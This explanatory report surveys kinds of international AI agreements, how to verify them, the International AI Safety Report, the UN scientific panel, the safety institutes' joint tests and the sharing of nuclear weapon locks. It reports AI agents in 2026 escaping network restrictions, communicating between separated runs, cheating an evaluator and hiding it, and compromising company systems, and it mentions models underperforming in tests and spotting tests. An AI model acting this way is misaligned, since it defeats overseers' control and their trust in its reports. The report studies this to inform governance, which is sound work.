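# Types of international agreement on AI: sharing knowledge, transferring resources, pooling, emergency preparedness and regulation

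## Five kinds of agreement and how to compare them

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises between two or more states about how they build, use or share AI systems. The promises can be modest, such as sharing research about hazards, or sweeping, such as never training a model above a certain size. States have economic reasons to make them, since common rules ease trade in AI services, and they also have security reasons. An unrestrained race in military AI would be expensive and could end in war, and an accident or misuse in one country can cause harm in many others.

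Diplomats began to take the idea seriously in 2023. Three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. That November, twenty-eight nations at a summit in Britain agreed to commission a joint report on the science of AI. Within a year, the push for a single world agency had faded. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes this to the variety of problems and actors involved and to the state of geopolitics.

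Harack, Trager and colleagues give the fullest list of types of international AI agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025. They sort agreements by what it takes to verify them, and define verification as any process through which the parties assess whether the others are keeping their commitments.

### The catalogue

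The list has five families and 21 entries. In the two "transfer" families, the sending state provides something and the receiving state gets it.

| Family | Entry | What the parties promise |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share research | A state gives others its findings in an agreed field. |
| | Share knowledge of AI risks and opportunities | States report new hazards and industry data to each other or to a common body. |
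| | Share AI development knowledge | A state teaches another how to build and run AI systems, including practical know-how. |
| | Share safety-enhancing technologies | A state hands over technology that makes the other's systems safer. |
| Transfer resources: means of development | Share AI chips | A state supplies processors specialised for AI, and the receiver keeps them from forbidden users and uses. |
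| | Share access to compute (computing power) | A state lets another run work on chips that stay on its own soil. |
| | Training programmes | A state trains another's AI professionals. |
| Transfer resources: access to AI systems | Transfer completed models | A state hands over a trained model, and the receiver guards it. |
| | Provide API access | A state lets another use a model over the internet and keeps the model itself at home. |
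| Transfer resources: benefits | Cash transfers | A state pays others according to what certain businesses earn. |
| | Deploy AI-enabled devices as aid | A state puts its machines to work abroad and keeps ownership. |
| | Transfer AI-enabled devices | A state gives the machines away, and the receiver promises not to pass them on. |
| Pool resources | Toward an international goal | States put money, chips or staff into a common project, for instance on the UN's development goals. |
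| | Toward defensive AIs | States jointly build systems that protect against rogue AI. |
| | Toward transformative AI | States jointly build AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. |
| | Systemically risky AI only in a singular project | States build AI that could endanger humanity as a whole in one joint project and nowhere else. |
| Prepare for emergencies | Computational emergency detection and response | States set up systems that spot dangerous computations, warn the others and respond. |
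| Regulate: development | AI development in data centres | States apply common rules to the training of models. |
| | Fine-tuning and online learning | States apply common rules to later changes in a trained model. |
| Regulate: deployment | Inference (running a trained model) in data centres | States apply common rules to what models do in use. |
| | Sensitive mobile AI-enabled devices | States apply common rules to AI in machines that move, above all weapons. |

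Some entries are much broader than others. "AI development in data centres" covers both a ceiling on the size of models and a ban on certain training data, which would be quite different treaties. The emergency family has only one entry because Harack and colleagues consider only emergencies that show up in computations. They also warn that thinking on the subject is at an early stage.

They also call the entries ideal types, each drawn artificially narrow to show what it takes to check it. Real treaties mix them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, couples a rule against acquiring weapons with help for civilian nuclear power. Within the catalogue, the singular project makes sense only if states pool resources and ban everybody else from the same work. The mixing also happens across institutions. In climate policy, treaties, a scientific panel, development banks and a Green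 Climate Fund work side by side, with no body in charge of the rest. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI governance to develop the same way, and lists the drawbacks as gaps, duplication, and states that shop around for the forum they like best.

### Why verification decides what states can agree

In this example, two states, A and B, have each promised to keep their AI training below a ceiling. Each can keep the promise or cheat. The numbers below are illustrative values of each outcome for A and B, in that order.

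| | B keeps the promise | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by cheating whether B keeps the promise (5 against 3) or cheats (1 against 0). B reasons the same way, so both cheat and get 1, although each would get 3 if both kept the promise.

Repeated dealings can sustain the deal, provided that cheating is discovered. Suppose that after each round the two states deal with each other again with probability *d*, and that B stops cooperating for good once it discovers that A has cheated. If discovery takes *k* rounds, A receives 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after. A's average over the expected life of the relationship is then 5 − 4*d*<sup>*k*</sup> a round, compared with 3 if it is honest. Honesty is therefore at least as good for A only if *d*<sup>*k*</sup>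 is at least one half. If B finds out after one round, a 50% chance of further dealings is enough. If B takes four rounds, the chance must be at least about 84%. If B never finds out, A gains by cheating however long the relationship lasts.

Harack and colleagues make this argument without numbers. They add that detection achieves little unless someone punishes the violator, but they leave enforcement aside. That is a big omission, though the history they cite supports what they say about verification. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. States demand more verification when a hidden violation could do more harm, and they may demand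 a lot for powerful AI.

### Who checks whom, and what it costs them

The Prover is the state that tries to show that it is complying, and the Verifier is the state or institution that assesses the evidence. In a mutual limit, every party plays both roles.

Unilateral checking needs no help from the Prover. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century relied on it and had no inspectors, because nobody thought a state could hide a programme of battleship building. Today, satellites and spies can reveal a large data centre, but they cannot reliably reveal what its chips are calculating. To find that out, the Verifier needs cooperative checking, in which the Prover opens its facilities or supplies evidence.

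Even a willing Prover that can show what its declared laboratories do has trouble proving a negative claim, such as that it has no secret laboratory. Verifiers therefore start from the state's declarations and look for omissions. They can also count AI chips. The number of chips is finite, so each one with a known and permitted use leaves fewer that could be used for something else.

The information that proves compliance may also expose secrets, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. An inspector who counts warheads at a base also learns how the base works. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly out of fear that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The tradeoff is mild for a commercial chatbot and severe for military AI, where even the location of the chips may be secret.

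One way to ease the tension between verification and secrecy is to put an intermediary between the two sides. In direct verification, the Verifier examines the activity itself. In indirect verification, it examines the Prover's own regulators, much as international bodies for civil aviation and finance check whether states have written common standards into national law. Verifiers tend to prefer direct checks because they give better information, while Provers prefer indirect ones because they keep foreigners further from their secrets.

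### Checking a computation without seeing it

Two tools might ease the tradeoff much further. Confidential computing is a protection built into some leading AI chips. It lets two parties agree on a program, run it on secret data and receive only the result, with proof from the hardware that the agreed program is the one that ran. A neutral mutually verified data centre is a facility in the hands of a third party that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. Nothing enters or leaves it without the consent of both. Harack and colleagues combine the two as follows:

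1. The Prover trains or runs a model in its own data centre, where both sides have inspected the hardware. The hardware issues cryptographic commitments, short strings that tie the Prover to particular data without revealing them.
2. The Prover later sends the data in encrypted form to the neutral data centre. Machines there compare the data with the strings. A match proves that these are the data from the original job.
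3. The Verifier sends in its tests, which it also keeps secret, and the tests run on the Prover's data.
4. Both sides learn the result, and the neutral data centre deletes the data.

The commitments can come from the chips' confidential-computing features or from separate devices on the network. Using separate devices requires new equipment, but it avoids having to trust a chip that nobody can fully inspect without destroying it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for such a device, which would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and record a timestamped fingerprint of all traffic. On request, the Prover would have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

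No existing system does all this. The method works only for rules that software can test. On its own it cannot cover a model that uses the internet, which is a serious gap now that so many AI systems do. Nobody has published a robust solution to the neutral data centre's security problems, and Harack and colleagues call the centre's feasibility a major crux for the whole field. If the centre proves unworkable, there are cruder options. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require chips that inspectors cannot adequately check to be switched off.

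### How verifiable each family is

Harack and colleagues rate one or two example agreements in each family.

| Family | Example | If states began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
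| Pool resources | Pool toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limitations" amount to the condition that the sending state must find the risk of misuse tolerable. Better technology helps only slightly with this, because a receiving state can never fully prove what it will later do with knowledge or chips. Pooling is rated highest because member states can monitor a common institution from the inside. The rating for regulation of data centres changes most between the two columns because of the tools just described.

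These are expert estimates from July 2025, not measurements, and "today" means that month. They rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites matter too.
- Better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can achieve.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
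- Treaties may have to cover even those secret uses in detail.

A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions, so this is a sensible way to build a margin of safety. But the first two assumptions make the "Yes" for data centres less certain. If small sites matter, someone has to find the undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how enforcement holds up as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, and concludes that the search for hidden capacity fails first. Satellites can pick out a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. The paper does not rule out secret sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is actively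 hiding its chips.

Their 10,000-chip limit comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, the rating has much stronger support for data centres that the Prover has declared than for undeclared ones.

### Other ways to divide the field

Sorting by what it takes to check an agreement is only one choice, and some things drop out of sight. In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies by what the body would do. They arrived at seven models:

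- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilising relations and responding to emergencies
- joint research
- distributing benefits or access

Most of these have a rough counterpart among the five families. Political consensus has none, because Harack and colleagues include only agreements that somebody could in principle check, which rules out declarations of shared intent. Yet declarations, principles and voluntary codes make up much of what AI diplomacy has produced so far. Maas and Villalobos also divide the "regulate" family in two, because negotiating an agency that helps states align their laws is different from negotiating one that can inspect and forbid.

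The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online overview by an advocacy group, divides the field into red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements. It separates outright prohibitions from standards for permitted work, whereas the catalogue would put both under "regulate". The institute also looked for existing initiatives in each category and found none for emergency response or compliance mechanisms. Its survey may be out of date, since it still describes the UN's scientific panel on AI as forthcoming.

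In Koopmanschap and Barten's account, an agreement of any type on these lists has rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms that check compliance. Two treaties from the same family can share every rule and still differ in who decides that a breach has occurred. Sorting agreements into the five families doesn't capture that difference, or how many states take part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats a bargain between two states and a multilateral treaty with its own inspectorate as separate cases, since the same mechanism may suit one and not the other.

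The catalogue has gaps too. It has no entry for limits on research, as opposed to limits on training or using models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with limits on research.

The five families also don't cover how an agreement ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies when the whole treaty lapses; they mainly deal with states that want to leave early. For a limit on AI, Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that a party has time to respond if an outsider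 starts to catch up. Harack and colleagues come closest to the subject when they discuss where to put the hardware. A state that has moved much of its compute into a neutral data centre cannot take all of it back if it leaves the agreement.

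## Sharing research and knowledge of risks: the International AI Safety Report and the safety institutes

States already exchange some knowledge about AI, so knowledge-sharing agreements, the first family in the catalogue, are the easiest to study in practice. These agreements cover several kinds of knowledge, which carry different risks. One kind is research findings, such as a new way to detect deception by a model. Another is knowledge of risks, such as a warning about a hazard. A third is development knowledge, the know-how for building and running AI systems, which Harack and colleagues suggest could be shared through confidential technical reports, infrastructure designs and site visits.

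Development knowledge is the most sensitive of these, because it makes the receiving state better at building almost any AI system. A warning that a certain kind of AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breaks out of test environments mainly helps the receiver avoid an accident, but a lesson in keeping a large training run stable is as useful for a weapon as for a medical model. The sending state can't take the lesson back, and much of it is in people's heads, where inspectors can't count it. Before sharing anything sensitive, a sending state will want to know that the receiver won't pass it on or divert it to forbidden uses such as military projects, and can guard it against theft. Harack and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could cover only general methods that no company owns.

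The boundary between these kinds of knowledge is blurry, though, because a detailed description of a hazard can double as a set of instructions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that people who test AI should be as transparent as possible, but it would withhold sensitive details about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and about ways to defeat a model's safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

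### The International AI Safety Report

The joint report that governments commissioned at the British summit in November 2023 has become a series, the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montréal, chairs it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Montréal.

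A team of more than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of government nominees. Twenty-nine states, including China but not the United States, had a nominee on the panel, as did the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The nominees gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

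The process as described does not require governments or companies to hand anything over. The writers synthesise existing research, which for this edition means research published before December 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and fifteen other companies reviewed the draft, but reviewers decide what to reveal. Harack and colleagues limit their knowledge family to information that isn't public, so strictly speaking the Safety Report is a borderline case. It provides a common reading of the published evidence, which governments that distrust each other might not accept from a single national agency.

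Developers hold much of the evidence that Bengio and colleagues would like to have. Companies usually disclose little about their training data. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property, but withholding this information can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. This matters for safety because developers can filter training data to keep some dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological threats, out of a model. Leading companies also run models internally that are more capable than any outsiders can study. Outsiders can't repeat the work either, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

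No sharing agreement could fill some of the other gaps, because nobody has the knowledge yet. Developers can't reliably predict from pre-release tests what a model will do in use, so a state could share all its test results in good faith and still give a false picture of the danger. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Some models also perform worse in tests than elsewhere, and models increasingly detect that they are in a test.

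There is also little evidence about how well companies' safety practices work, partly because few people report incidents. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that should produce more evidence, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to tell how useful these will be.

An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition described loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. Three months later, agents at OpenAI began to behave in ways that made that judgement look less certain.

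### The UN's scientific panel

The UN now has its own scientific body on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, for terms that run until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China, Russia and the United States' European allies in favour, as Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel said in July that its members serve in a personal capacity and answer to no government or company. Its co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report.

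By late 2026 the panel had produced two documents. The *Preliminary Report* of 1 July covers seven areas, from the economy to human rights, so it is much broader than the Safety Report, which narrowed its scope in 2026 partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. The *Preliminary Report*'s central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Governments had the report before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

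The other document, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is a short brief from September 2026 about a single incident. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that three conditions had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

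People did stop the agents, so the incident doesn't strictly contradict the Safety Report's judgement in February. But it suggests that a yearly cycle is too slow for reporting hazards, so the panel's plan to publish briefs between its annual reports is sensible. The panel's main sources on the incident were disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an independent investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. If the companies hadn't chosen to publish what they knew, the panel would have had very little to assess.

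### The institutes' network and its joint tests

Government institutes that test AI systems have had their own network since 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and the exchange of testing practice it has planned with the United States would be separate from the network.

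The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the British science ministry, DSIT, announced that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety" and describes the work fairly well, since members mostly compare ways of measuring what models do.

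They have published three joint tests.

| Date | Who led or reported it | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The American, British and Singaporean institutes | A pilot, in which they put a model through two different testing platforms |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom | How well models follow safety rules in different languages, with further work on cybersecurity |
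| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud) and the United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | How safely models behave as agents, and how well other models judge them |

The pilot mainly compared methods. Members documented how each had run the tests, discussed how differences in method affected the results, and ran the model on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well their tools worked together. NIST, the American standards agency, reported lessons about procedure and gave the model's scores much less weight. The second exercise took the same approach to languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), it was meant to build a better shared way to test models across many languages.

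The third exercise was the most elaborate. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one strand, which tested two models as agents in nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators then assessed the same behaviour with the judges' verdicts in front of them. This also tested whether a model can be trusted to grade another, which matters to the institutes because reading transcripts in nine languages takes a lot of staff. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the tests in the cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Here too the participants cared more about flaws in the method than about how the models scored.

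The joint tests' modest aim makes them politically easy, because an institute can share a scoring rule without exposing anything about its country's best models. It also means that governments learn little from them about which models are dangerous. The tests seem to have stopped. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who does what in these exercises, found no published exercise after one in July 2025, which the United States had stayed out of. The network has since turned to written guidance. When members met in Seoul in 2026, they had just completed their first document on best practice, which UK AISI describes as advice for independent testers. It covers how to choose a test for a given purpose, make two sets of results comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities so that a weak test doesn't make the model look harmless.

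An institute also needs access to models before it has anything to share, and it can lose that access. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to give UK AISI their new models before release, and had then reversed the decision (carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). While the request stood, Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain coordinates the network and has one of its best-known institutes, but its access to American models before release depended on the US government's consent.

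### Is the information authentic, and is it complete?

None of these bodies requires a state to reveal what it would prefer to keep secret. An agreement that did would need the shared information to be what Harack and colleagues call *authentic* and *complete*. Information is authentic if it is true as far as the sending institution knows and comes from a process that both sides have agreed. It is complete if the sender has withheld nothing that the agreement covers. Harack and colleagues adapted these terms from nuclear inspection, which uses "correctness" and "completeness". They replaced "correctness" because a state may honestly share a finding that nobody yet knows to be correct, as often happens in AI research.

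They list at least four ways for a receiving state to check authenticity:

1. **Check the finding directly.** The receiver repeats the experiment or follows the proof. This works very well where it is possible, but some claims are too expensive to repeat. A claim about how a billion-dollar training run went is one of them.
2. **Talk to the people who did the work.** This is fine between friendly laboratories. It is hard to make credible when the stakes are high, since a secretive state can choose whom the visitors meet and what those people say.
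3. **Trust the process.** The receiver gets access to the digital systems in which the sender produces or stores the information, and can see for itself that the report matches the records.
4. **Compare with other sources.** The receiver sets the information against what its own intelligence services know, or what states it trusts have found.

The institutes' joint tests are a small example of direct checking, since several members can examine the same model. They also show why the definition includes an agreed process. Two institutes can honestly get different results from the same model because they phrased a question or scored an answer differently. Unless they agree on the method beforehand, neither can tell such a difference from a false report. The network's work on making test results comparable would therefore be useful groundwork for a stricter agreement.

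Completeness is much harder to check than authenticity. The receiver can examine a document for faults, but proving that nothing was withheld is as hard as proving that no secret laboratory exists. Counting chips helps to find hidden training runs, but it is less useful here because a dangerous discovery may need only a few researchers and modest equipment. Harack and colleagues accept that proof of completeness may be impossible in some fields.

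They see two partial solutions. One is for the parties to build a reporting system that captures all the research from every possible source. This could work if all research of a certain type is done by a limited number of people in a few known facilities, as might be the case when it needs rare equipment or a special licence. It suits most AI research poorly because so many companies and universities do it.

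The other solution is to collect several kinds of evidence, on the theory that a state can manipulate one source of information more easily than many. Suppose a state reports 40 AI incidents in a year, and outsiders learn of 20 by other means, 10 of which are among the 40. The state has then reported half of the incidents that outsiders can check. If it reported half of the others too, the true total is about 80, and outsiders still don't know about 30 of them.

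The estimate is reliable only if the state doesn't know which incidents outsiders can see, and it usually has a fair idea. If it makes sure that the 40 incidents it reports include all 20 that outsiders know about, it will seem to have reported everything, and the estimate will drop to 40 however many others it has hidden. Parallel evidence is therefore quite good for detecting careless omissions but much weaker against deliberate concealment.

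### The example of disease outbreaks

A public health treaty, the International Health Regulations, requires nearly every state to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks. Harack and colleagues take the treaty as evidence that an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks is desirable and possible. They also call it a cautionary tale, because states have failed to report consistently during major health incidents.

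A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may amount to an international health emergency. An annex to the treaty lists four questions for the assessment: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must report. The WHO can also act on other sources, such as press reports, by asking the state for confirmation. The state then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

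The Covid-19 pandemic tested these rules from the start. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the rules allow. States also have a reason to stay silent. South African scientists promptly announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from the region. The treaty has no penalty for late reporting that could outweigh the harm from such bans.

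Getting states to report AI incidents would probably be harder than getting them to report outbreaks. An outbreak fills hospitals and crosses borders, so a government can't hide it for long. But an AI system that deceives its developers during a test may leave no trace outside the company. Often the government won't know about it, because the developers hold the information, and it would first have to make them report to it. States also have no agreed counterpart to the four questions for AI, so a state could always argue that an incident was too minor to report, and the others couldn't show that it had broken its promise.

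### Why partial sharing can still help

These objections count heavily against an agreement that promises complete information, but less against one that promises only authentic reports. If two states have agreed to limit their training runs, one large hidden run can defeat the purpose of the agreement. If a state fails to report a hazard, the reports it did send are still useful. A state that learns of half the hazards its rival has found is better off than one that learns of none, which is also why rivals have sometimes shared safety technology.

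The UN panel gives a further reason in its September brief: AI failures can cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. If three laboratories each see the same strange behaviour once, it looks like an accident to all of them until they compare notes. Even a few reports could be very useful in that case.

Partial sharing can create false reassurance. States will find it easiest to report the incidents that they handled well. A reader who took such a list for the full record would overestimate how well safeguards work, and might have judged better with no list at all. The receiving state can guard against this by treating a lack of reports as missing data and continuing to look for incidents through its own sources, as the WHO does with press reports.

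Harack and colleagues' favourable rating of sharing knowledge of risks is reasonable for a promise to send authentic reports, but too generous for a promise to send everything, given their own doubts about proving completeness. Negotiators could make completeness easier to check by limiting the promise to a small class of incidents that leave traces outside the company, such as an AI agent's intrusion into another firm's systems. Hugging Face, for example, was able to report the 2026 incident whether or not OpenAI did.

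## Sharing safety technology with a rival: locks for nuclear weapons

The last type of knowledge agreement in the catalogue covers safety-enhancing technologies. Under such an agreement, a state gives a rival a remedy for a hazard as well as a warning about it. The best-known example is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States told the Soviet Union about these locks in the early 1960s, when each had nuclear weapons aimed at the other.

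### What the locks do

A permissive action link (PAL) blocks a step needed for detonation until someone enters the right code. The code comes from higher up the chain of command, so the people guarding or carrying a weapon can't use it on their own. The first PALs were three-digit combination locks. Later ones take codes of up to twelve digits, disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, and sit so deep inside it that tampering ruins the weapon.

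The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires a weapon to always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. To prevent unauthorised detonation, PALs guard against deliberate misuse, and other devices guard against accidents such as fires and lightning strikes.

The Americans first worried about control of nuclear weapons within their own alliance. They had stationed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and inspectors found allied aircraft on the runway loaded with live American bombs, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The American military resisted, and installation was slow. In 1974 the Secretary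 of Defense learned that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no locks.

### Why the United States told the Soviet Union

Locks on American weapons could not stop a Soviet officer from launching a missile without orders. Such a launch could have destroyed an American city, and the US government might have mistaken it for a deliberate attack. The United States would therefore have benefited from tighter control over Soviet weapons, even though it would have preferred the Soviet Union not to have them.

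The United States shared information and basic designs rather than finished locks. It shared some of this publicly, as when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks at an arms control symposium in Michigan in December 1962. It is unclear how much difference the information made, because the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to control its weapons tightly.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses this case and several later ones to explain when such transfers succeed. He argues that success depends on how complex the technology is and how far the two sides trust each other. The early PALs were simple enough that Soviet engineers could design their own once they knew that a coded switch was worth having. The Americans could explain the idea without revealing how their warheads worked, so very little trust was necessary.

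More complex safety technology is closely tied to the design of the weapon, and much of the relevant skill isn't written down. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Ding's argument that engineers from both countries have to work together for a long time to share it, and that each side risks exposing sensitive information. A general willingness to help therefore isn't enough. American and Russian weapons laboratories did build working relationships of this kind after the Soviet Union collapsed.

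The American attempt to share safety technology with China failed. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science after their political opening in the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer and eager to learn. Contacts between their weapons laboratories broke down in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The two governments later opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear threats. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

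Ding's theory rests on a handful of cases, all with the United States as the sender. But it explains why the transfer to the Soviet Union worked at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, which trust alone can't explain. It also suggests that a state should share safety technology early, while it is still simple enough to explain.

### The offer that Pakistan distrusted

After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to give PALs to Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons three years earlier. It decided not to, according to a New York Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). AFP's account of the same report gives two obstacles, legal restrictions and Pakistan's suspicion that American technology in its warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that the United States could use to turn the weapons off.

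The suspicion was reasonable. A recipient can check a research finding by repeating the experiment, but a finished lock is hard to examine because it is designed to resist tampering. Pakistan would have had to install a device it couldn't fully inspect in the weapons its security depended on. The Soviet Union never faced this problem because it received an idea and could build the lock itself.

The Americans, for their part, feared that helping with safety would also make the receiver stronger. Engineers need to know a lot about a warhead to fit a modern PAL, and while doing so they could teach the receiver how to build a better warhead. Even a lock completely separate from the warhead has military value, because a rival can then spread its weapons out in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, without losing control over them. American commanders came to accept PALs partly for this reason.

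Pakistan is an imperfect test of Ding's theory, though, because the law might have prevented the transfer even if the two countries had been on close terms. The legal restrictions probably included the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the nuclear powers it recognises from helping any other state make nuclear weapons. That treaty didn't exist in 1962, and it later recognised the Soviet Union as a nuclear power.

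The refusal also didn't end American help. Between 2001 and 2007 the US government set aside more than $100 million for nuclear security in Pakistan, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The programme included detection equipment, advice on good practice and technical measures against unauthorised use. The two states could agree on many kinds of help as long as no American device went inside a Pakistani warhead.

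### Which AI safety research could rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the PAL case and ask what would be safe to share in AI. They judge joint research by four risks:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival's AI to catch up or pull ahead.
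- It could expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's power grid.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly built software.

The American fear about PALs falls mostly under the second and third of these, and the Pakistani fear is a version of the last. Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of research.

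| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival's AI | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

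**Verification mechanisms**, such as a way to confirm how much compute a developer used in training, do well because a method for confirming a claim about a system rarely improves the system. The parties can also limit checks to properties they all know about in advance. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But some mathematical methods for proving that software behaves as specified can reveal properties its developers didn't know about, and work on verification hardware may require detailed knowledge of each side's chips.

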